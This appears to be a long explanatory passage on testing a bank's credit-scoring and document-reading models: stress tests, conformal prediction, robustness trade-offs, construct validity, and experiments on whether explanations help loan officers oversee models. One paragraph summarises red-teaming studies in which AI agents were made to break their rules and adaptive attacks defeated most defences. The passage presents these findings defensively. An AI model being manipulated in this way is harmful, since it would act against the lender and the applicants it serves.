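The bank could test its model for a recession in four steps:

1. Choose the metrics and their thresholds before seeing any results.
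2. Train on loans from before the last downturn and test on loans that were running during it, using only what the bank knew when each person applied.
3. Build a harsher scenario by lowering incomes and recalculating every linked feature. If our applicant's income falls by 10 percent to 21,600 euros, their debt ratio rises from 0.50 to 0.56.
4. Raise the chance of default for people whose features stay the same, because more of them will lose their jobs after getting the loan.

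The fourth step is easy to forget. The model has no input for unemployment, so its predictions can't react to it. Suppose a recession doubles everyone's odds of default, and apply this to the 1,000 approved loans from the earlier calibration example:

| Average prediction | Loans | Repaid in a normal year | Repaid in the downturn | Gap in the downturn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 percent | 200 | 76 percent | 61 percent | 23 points |
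| 90 percent | 300 | 88 percent | 79 percent | 11 points |
| 96 percent | 500 | 97 percent | 94 percent | 2 points |

Defaults rise from 99 to about 171, and the expected calibration error rises from 2.7 to 8.9 points, above the bank's threshold of 3. The order of the three bands stays the same, so a metric that measures only ranking would barely change. Even if the model had been perfectly calibrated before the recession, the bank would have to raise its cut-off from 80 to 89 percent to keep lending only to people whose actual chance of repaying is at least 80 percent.

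The result depends on the assumed doubling. *An extendable, integrated, and dynamic approach to forecasting and stress-testing credit risk* (2026) simulates a loan portfolio under stress, and the yearly default rate it reaches, above 11 percent, likewise depends on the chosen scenario. Banking supervisors limit the choice of scenario. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) describes supervisory stress tests in which lenders re-evaluate consumer credit models under prescribed adverse economic paths.

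Stable performance under shocks is of little use if the model performed poorly to begin with. *Machine Learning Enabled Early Warning System For Financial Distress* (2025) reports that shocks to inflation, growth and other inputs barely affected one of its models. But that model ranked cases correctly only 46 percent of the time before the shock and 47 percent after it, both below the 50 percent expected from random ranking.

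### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's estimate into a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Suppose the bank once lent to 999 randomly chosen applicants regardless of their scores, and kept their records out of training. For 90 percent coverage, it would

1. calculate an error for each of these loans, defined as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened
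2. sort the errors and take the 900th smallest, say 0.62
3. give each new applicant a set with every outcome whose error would be at most 0.62.

An applicant with a 71 percent chance of repaying gets a set containing only "repay", because the error would be 0.29 for repaying and 0.71 for defaulting. Someone with a 50 percent chance gets both outcomes, and the bank could send such cases to a loan officer.

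The guarantee holds for any model, provided that the 999 loans and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new applicant's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 errors, so it is among the 900 smallest at least 90 percent of the time.

But the 90 percent is an average over all applicants. If the model is calibrated, 29 percent of applicants with a predicted 71 percent chance of repaying will default, and for them the set "repay" is wrong. The bank can get a guarantee for each of groups A and B by calibrating on them separately, but it can't get one for every individual.

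Exchangeability is also a strong assumption for a lender. Its ordinary records cover only the applicants it accepted, so the example needed an experiment. A recession also breaks the assumption. Suppose that in a normal year, out of every 100 applicants, 7 default after getting the set "repay" and 3 repay after getting the set "default". If a recession changes these numbers to 14 and 2, coverage falls from 90 to 84 percent, and the bank won't know until the loans go bad.

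### Language models

The bank's document reader needs other tests, because nobody can list all the ways to write a letter. The bank could test consistency under rewording by having staff rewrite 500 letters without changing the facts, then counting how often the model extracts the correct income from both versions. If none of the 500 pairs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent.

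Resistance to hostile instructions is harder to establish. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3 percent, and larger or more capable models were not reliably safer. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences, most of which had been reported to stop nearly all attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. Newer models may well do better, but the fact that few past attacks succeeded against a system is weak evidence that it will resist future ones.

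An attack that rarely works on a single attempt can also become likely to succeed when repeated. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The bank should therefore report how often an attacker succeeds within a set number of attempts. It should also limit the damage a successful attack can do, for example by not letting the document reader approve loans.

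### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that, in a simple setting, a model can't be both robust and highly accurate. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) gives a numerical example. One strong feature, either 1 or −1, points to the right answer 90 percent of the time. There are also many weak features, say 10,000, each of which leans towards the right answer by 0.1 and has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging them reduces the noise to 0.01, so the average is almost always right. But an attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.2 towards the wrong answer makes the average almost always wrong. The same shift can't turn the strong feature from 1 to −1, so a robust model relies on that feature and is only 90 percent accurate.

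Changed conditions can create a similar conflict. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that models often get part of their accuracy from shortcuts that work only in one environment. It recommends relying on features that cause the outcome, which should still predict it when conditions change. This is good advice, but a bank will find it hard to prove which features cause repayment.

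Other researchers deny that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict. *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness* (Yang et al., 2020) found that images of different classes in standard datasets are further apart than the permitted changes could bridge. A classifier that is both accurate and robust should therefore exist, and the conflict would come from current training methods. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang et al., 2022) attributes the conflict to the usual definition of robustness, which requires the same answer throughout a neighbourhood even if the correct answer varies within it. This objection is especially strong for credit decisions, where income should affect the answer.

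So far, robust image models have nearly always been less accurate than ordinary ones. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary models. The robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design, depending on the benchmark, and only two were more accurate. About half of these pairings are approximate. Some entries on RobustBench combine a robust model with an ordinary one and reach about 95.2 percent accuracy on unaltered photographs and 68 to 70 percent under attack. Their accuracy on unaltered photographs is slightly higher than that of the leaderboard's ordinary model, but the best ordinary models reach 99.5 percent.

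The loss of accuracy seems smaller for credit models, judging by Niewzwaag and colleagues' rankings, though the defaulters missed in their study are a reason for caution. The effect on accuracy also depends on the kind of robustness and the amount of data. According to *Implementing Responsible AI*, resilience to wrong labels in the training data tends to go together with accuracy. Resistance to attacks may improve accuracy when training data are scarce and reduce it when they are plentiful.

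*A.I. Robustness* (2022) also reviews evidence that adversarial training can create large differences in accuracy and robustness between groups in the data. The bank should therefore repeat its fairness tests after adversarial training and measure robustness separately for groups A and B.

Robust training can also help with explanation. Tsipras and colleagues found that robustly trained image models learn patterns closer to human perception. Their gradient maps tend to follow the outlines of objects, while an ordinary model's maps look like noise. These maps could help an investigator see why the forgery detector flagged a payslip. But they describe the robust model, so the bank would have to use that model, accept any loss of accuracy, and still check the maps on altered payslips.

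## Whether the mappings are sound

The bank now has a table that links each principle to requirements, metrics, methods and evidence. Whether the table is any good depends on four things:

- **Coverage:** does every requirement have something that secures or demonstrates it?
- **Validity:** does each metric measure the concept it is supposed to measure?
- **Separability:** can different teams handle the categories separately?
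- **Composition:** if the system meets all the parts, does it meet the principle?

### Empty cells in an early mapping

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, link the EU expert group's seven requirements to documents and explanation methods. They start from contractual trust, the belief that a system will keep to a particular contract, written or implied. In their view, all trust in AI is of this kind, so anyone who talks about trusting a system should say which contract they mean.

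Suppose a credit model is right half the time overall but nearly always right about salaried applicants. If an explanation reveals this pattern, a loan officer can trust the model under a narrower contract, "correct for salaried applicants", even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

Each EU requirement can serve as a source of contracts. The table by Jacovi and colleagues splits the seven into 25 factors. For each factor it lists suitable documents, such as model cards (standard summaries of a model's performance and limits), and suitable explanation methods or analyses. Where they had nothing to list, the cell says "N/A". Here is a count of those cells:

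| EU requirement | Factors | No document | No method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Technical robustness and safety | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Privacy and data governance | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Transparency | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Accountability | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 5 | 10 |

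Only 13 of the 25 factors have both a document and a method, and three have neither: fallback plans, telling people that they are dealing with a machine, and accessibility.

Some of the blanks are harmless, because the last column is mostly about explanation and the bank doesn't need an explanation method to measure accuracy. Accountability has the most blanks because it depends on people. No analysis of the model can give a declined applicant redress, for example.

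Some filled cells are more worrying. For privacy and data protection, the table lists the removal of protected attributes, such as ethnic origin, but this would not stop an attacker from working out who was in the training data. For human oversight, it lists explanations in recommender systems, which seem to have little to do with a loan officer reversing a refusal. Counting filled cells therefore overstates the coverage.

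Later schemes have filled several of the blanks, though mostly with procedures. Companies using Singapore's AI Verify are asked for documents on safety, accountability and human oversight, and European standard-setters have drafted a standard on oversight. The German association VDE grades complaints channels, which covers part of redress. COMPL-AI includes tests for watermarks, but its row for human oversight is empty. Accessibility is still barely covered. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues found no technical counterpart for it even when they considered only explanations.

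A table with no blanks would still cover only the requirements someone thought to list. Tidjon and Khomh's list, for example, has no heading for accuracy.

### Construct validity

The bank can count how many applicants it approves, but it can't observe fairness or oversight directly. To measure either, it has to choose something it can observe and assume that this is connected to the concept. Social scientists call a concept measured this way a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which the measurement captures it.

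Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this idea into research on algorithmic fairness. One of their examples is the models that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. These models are meant to find the patients with the greatest needs, but many predict future costs instead. Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs, because costs also depend on access to care, so a model could predict costs perfectly and still choose the wrong patients. Only 18 percent of the patients one model selected were Black.

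A measurement should also be reliable, meaning it gives similar results when the thing it measures hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach mention an experienced New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next. The teaching is unlikely to have changed that much.

Some researchers call fairness "essentially contested" because people hold different and sometimes conflicting ideas of it. So arguments about fairness metrics, such as whether to use equalised odds or predictive parity, are often about values.

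Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity and treat validity as a matter of degree. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) applies their framework to a measure of gender bias in ranking algorithms, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies it to language models used as judges, like those in Aithos's tests of legal compliance.

The same seven aspects can be used to test the link from explanation to human oversight, the most common link in mappings of this kind. The bank might measure oversight as the share of scores that reach a loan officer with a faithful explanation.

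| Aspect | Question | Applied to the bank's metric |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does it look plausible? | Yes, since an officer who sees reasons seems better placed to object |
| Content validity | Does it cover the whole concept? | No, it leaves out the officer's time, training and authority |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | Compare it with the share of planted mistakes that officers catch |
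| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something else? | It may reflect how much the bank spends on software |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related outcomes? | Officers with explanations should reverse more wrong refusals |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support well-founded claims about the concept? | Trained officers should oversee better than untrained ones, but the metric gives both the same score |
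| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | The bank may buy better charts instead of giving officers more time |

The metric already fails on content and hypothesis validity. Convergent and predictive validity depend on how people behave, which researchers have studied in experiments.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the four apartment-price experiments mentioned earlier, which involved 3,800 people in total. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Four groups had help from a linear model, one group for each combination of two or eight features and visible or hidden coefficients. A fifth group had no model. Everyone judged the same apartments, and the predictions were the same for nearly all of them, so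 differences between the four groups with a model came almost entirely from how it was presented.

People who could see the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they didn't follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made them more accurate. The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

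A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave similar results. In the third, 1,000 people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those with a visible model corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual essentially removed the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra detail had distracted people from the odd layout. A warning such as "few past applicants resemble this one" might therefore help a bank more than another chart.

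*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations made with LIME. About 100 people in each group decided whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative. The AI alone was right 84 percent of the time, and people alone were right 82 percent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence were right 89 percent of the time. Those who also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI were right 88 percent of the time, which was not significantly different. The pattern was the same for book reviews and for questions from a law school admission test.

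On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong, which the averages did not show. In a hypothetical example, a bank's loan officers review 1,000 applications, and the model is right about 840 of them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Officers accept a correct score | 94 percent (790 cases) | 96 percent (806 cases) |
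| Officers correct a wrong score | 60 percent (96 cases) | 50 percent (80 cases) |
| Correct decisions in total | 886 | 886 |

Overall accuracy is the same, but officers catch 16 fewer mistakes. For human oversight under Article 14, the second row matters more than the last.

These experiments are several years old and used simple tasks and paid online workers. Newer evidence is broader but not much more encouraging. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. People with an AI and explanations did better than people with no help, but the average gain over people who had the AI alone was small, based on 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so even this small average may be too high.

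Haag found no significant effect of the type of explanation, but a loan experiment suggests that type can matter in particular settings. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people decide on eight loan requests each. Feature-based explanations didn't make people more accurate than the other kinds of AI help did. Counterfactuals raised accuracy and made people rely more on the AI when it was right, although people found them harder to understand. These results modestly support using counterfactuals with loan officers as well as applicants, but each person made only eight decisions, and the experiment needs repeating with people who do the job every day.

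One possible reason for the weak results is that explanations often tell people what they already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed data from two earlier studies. It found that in the reviews used by Bansal and colleagues, the highlighted words added little information that people lacked. In the other study, where people tried to detect deceptive texts, all three types of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts who received an explanation of the AI's overall logic became better at judging their own ability, and then delegated to the AI more often and more effectively. How much explanations help therefore depends on the task and on what people already know.

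Explanations can also pull people towards the model's answer. In a house-price experiment in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), people who saw SHAP values alone tended to stay closer to the model's prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the AI's explanations reported relying on it more, while those who used the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. The second result is only a correlation, but it gives some reason to show the loan officer the payslip next to the document reader's explanation.

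Feedback may matter more than the explanation. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies that compared people working with an AI against the better of the two working alone. Only 10 of the studies gave participants the right answer after each case. With explanations but no feedback, the pair did worse than the better one alone by 0.31 standard deviations. With both, the pair did better by 0.30, but the 95 percent interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so the benefit is uncertain. No study varied the feedback experimentally.

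Comparing a human-AI team with the better of the two working alone also doesn't isolate the effect of explanations. In Bansal and colleagues' beer experiment, people given AI help with explanations scored 88 percent, higher than either people or the AI alone. That counts as a success by this measure, but people given AI help without explanations did just as well.

If explanations need feedback to be useful, loan officers are poorly placed to benefit from them, because defaults take a long time to appear and nobody learns whether a declined applicant would have repaid.

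The link from explanation to oversight is therefore too weak to serve as evidence of oversight, so the bank should measure oversight directly. It could give each loan officer 200 old applications with known outcomes, plant wrong scores in 40 of them, and show explanations for a random half of the 200. Ten officers would together judge 400 planted mistakes. The bank should also count the correct scores that officers overturn, because an officer who overturned every score would catch every mistake.

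### Conflicts between principles

A mapping with separate rows makes it easy for an organisation to give each row to a different team. Bareis, in *The trustification of AI*, objects that lists of values hide the tensions between values by implying that each can stand alone. Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues give examples in *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI*: improving fairness between groups may reduce fairness between individuals, improving robustness may reduce accuracy, and privacy guarantees may affect explainability. Even within the fairness row, common metrics conflict whenever base rates differ between groups.

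Explanations can undermine privacy, most obviously when they use other people's records as examples. If the bank tells an applicant, "You resemble these three borrowers, who all defaulted", it has disclosed three people's finances. Shokri, Strobel and Zick also showed in 2021 that gradient-based explanations can help an attacker work out whether a particular record was in the training data.

Differential privacy doesn't automatically prevent this. Anything the bank computes from a differentially private model alone keeps the model's guarantee, but SHAP also needs a reference data set. If that set consists of real applicants, the bank is using their records a second time, and the model's guarantee doesn't cover the explanations. The privacy team could certify the model, and the explanation team could then release the information that the privacy team meant to protect.

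Privacy protection can also make a model less accurate for small groups. Suppose the bank publishes the default rate in each of two groups whose sizes are already public. One borrower can change a group's number of defaults by at most 1. The usual way to guarantee ε-differential privacy is to add random noise to that number with a standard deviation of √2/ε. At ε = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14 defaults, regardless of the group's size.

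| Group size | Typical error in defaults | Typical error in the default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 borrowers | 14 | 0.14 percentage points |
| 100 borrowers | 14 | 14 percentage points |

The large and small groups get the same privacy protection, but only the large group gets a usable estimate. The same problem arises when training a whole model, although that case is more complicated. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found in 2019 that differentially private training reduced neural networks' accuracy most for underrepresented groups.

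The bank's own requirements conflict too. The bank keeps logs to reconstruct refusals, but the GDPR requires it to delete data it no longer needs. Neither the accountability team nor the privacy team can decide alone how long a declined applicant's right to challenge the decision justifies keeping the record. Fairness testing raises a similar conflict when it needs data on ethnic origin.

The bank can keep the categories. Privacy and fairness specialists need different skills and can sensibly work separately most of the time. But they have to run their final tests on the same version of the model, together with the explanations that applicants will receive. If the privacy team adds noise after the fairness team has finished, the fairness results apply to a model that the bank no longer uses. The bank also needs a named person who can settle conflicts and record the reasons. The table by Jacovi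 and colleagues includes acknowledging trade-offs among its 25 factors but has no document for it.

### Whether the parts add up

An accurate model and a competent loan officer may each pass their own tests and still make worse decisions together than the model would by itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' participants would have been more accurate on average if they had simply copied the model. The 2024 meta-analysis that Berger and colleagues' work builds on likewise found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The bank therefore has to test the officer and the model together, but this isn't a reason to remove the officer, who may catch rare mistakes with serious consequences.

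Uncertainty also accumulates across requirements. Suppose the bank has 20 requirements, and each passed test leaves a 5 percent chance that the system doesn't meet the requirement. If these chances are independent, the probability that the system meets all 20 is 0.95^20, or 36 percent. Averaging the test results would hide this accumulated uncertainty, just as it can hide a single failed requirement.

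Researchers have done little to check whether meeting the separate technical requirements makes a system trustworthy. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers from AIES and FAccT, two leading conferences on AI ethics. They screened 235 articles containing the word "trustworthiness" and kept 43 that contributed to understanding the concept. Of these, 34 did not explicitly verify or validate anything. Verification here means producing objective evidence that a system has the specified characteristics, and validation means doing so under real conditions of use. The other nine did their checking in controlled settings.

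The figure of 34 may partly reflect the kinds of papers reviewed, since about a third of the 43 were normative and a philosophical argument may have nothing to validate. The choice of conferences also affected the results. Transparency appeared in 21 papers, but safety and reliability in only three each, probably in part because engineers who work on reliability tend to publish elsewhere. Even so, the review found seven themes in how the papers understood trustworthiness, and no agreement on how to measure it.

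Mehrotra and colleagues also found that researchers often confuse trust with trustworthiness. Trust is a state of mind that a survey can measure, and trustworthiness is whatever justifies that trust. If 80 percent of the bank's customers say they trust its credit model, the bank has measured trust. A persuasive but false explanation might raise the figure to 90 percent while making the bank less trustworthy.

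### Whether trustworthiness is a property at all

Some critics think trustworthiness shouldn't be broken into parts at all. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, argue that the EU's framework and similar ones treat trust as something engineers can build into a system and auditors can certify. In their view, trust is a relationship that develops over time and depends on respect, shared history and power. People who have experienced discrimination or surveillance may have good reason to distrust a system even if it complies with every principle. They conclude that trustworthiness is "a relation that people do or experience" rather than something a system has because it meets standards.

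They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. They propose four principles centred on long-term collaboration with communities: communitarianism, respect for others, integrity and design publicity. They want to adapt the existing tools rather than discard them, which they think would be infeasible. For the bank, this might mean involving a local migrants' association in deciding whether to use "years at current address" at all, and continuing to work with the association after the launch.

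The argument is strong when it concerns trust. If local banks turned away migrants for decades, a good calibration score won't persuade the migrants' children to apply. The argument is less convincing about trustworthiness, because people can fail to trust something that deserves it. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) treats trust as a relation between two parties, but trustworthiness as a property that someone can have independently of anyone who might trust them.

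They argue mainly against a different objection, that only humans can be trustworthy. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who belonged to the EU's expert group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" for this reason. The argument behind this view is that trustworthiness requires goodwill, suitable motives or moral obligations, and AI systems have none of these. On this view, calling them trustworthy is a category mistake, and we should speak only of reliable AI.

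Zanotti and colleagues reply that reliability leaves out too much. A system for detecting skin cancer may perform well in tests and still do worse on dark skin, or nobody may be responsible when it makes a wrong diagnosis. In their view, the term "trustworthy AI" is meant to cover both reliability and such ethical concerns. They accept that trusting a system differs from trusting a person, but argue that the two have a common core: the trusted party is reliable, reliability alone isn't enough, and the person who trusts is vulnerable.

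This is a good defence of the concerns but a weaker defence of the word "trustworthy". Asking for AI that is "reliable, fair and open to challenge" instead would lose very little, and Zanotti and colleagues accept that a different term is possible. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues suggest using "reliability" for the system and "trust" for the people behind it. That division suits the bank, because several hundred decision trees might disappoint an applicant, but only the people who run the bank can betray the applicant or answer for a refusal.

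Trustworthiness may also depend on people more than Zanotti and colleagues suggest. Bareis describes a common definition in which something is trustworthy for a particular person with regard to a particular task. The person matters in the credit scoring case discussed by Jacovi and colleagues, where the loan officer's risk is that an accepted applicant will default, while the applicant's risk is an undeserved refusal. A very cautious model could serve the officer well and the applicant badly.

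On this reading, Amugongo and colleagues are right that trustworthiness involves a relationship, but much of it is still testable once someone specifies the person and the task. The bank can measure how often it refuses people who would have repaid if it runs an experiment in which it lends to some applicants it would normally refuse. It can't give a single answer about trustworthiness that holds for everyone.

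### Organising work and proving trustworthiness

Splitting trustworthiness into separate parts helps auditors and buyers, because nobody can inspect it as a whole. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares the market for AI to a used-car market in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones. Buyers then discount every seller's claims, so a company that spends money on safety can't charge more for it. The paper proposes independent certification based on evidence that outsiders can check.

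They write for the Digital Trust Council, so their argument for certification deserves some caution. But they don't claim that current tests would be enough. They distinguish outputs, such as benchmark scores and fairness metrics, from outcomes, the effects on people once a system is in use. Most current tests measure outputs. They also describe trustworthiness as continuous and relational, which brings them closer to Amugongo and colleagues than their enthusiasm for certificates might suggest.

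A mapping can tolerate weak links when the bank uses it to organise work. If explanations turn out to do little for oversight, the bank has spent some money on charts, and the row for oversight has at least made somebody responsible for the problem. The same weakness is fatal when the bank uses the mapping as proof, because the conclusion at the top depends on every link below it. The evidence the bank needs therefore depends on what it wants to claim:

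| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "Someone is responsible for every requirement on our list." | The mapping, with a name in each row |
| "This version of the model meets our calibration requirement." | A test of that version with a valid metric and a threshold chosen in advance |
| "Our loan officers catch the model's mistakes." | An experiment with planted mistakes |
| "The whole system meets our requirements." | Tests of the model, explanations and staff together, with every conflict between requirements resolved |
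| "Applicants have good reason to trust us with their applications." | All of the above, plus data on wrongful refusals, a record of correcting them, and the views of the people affected |

A mapping alone supports only the first claim. An auditor could check the next three before the bank launches the model, but the evidence for the last takes years to collect.
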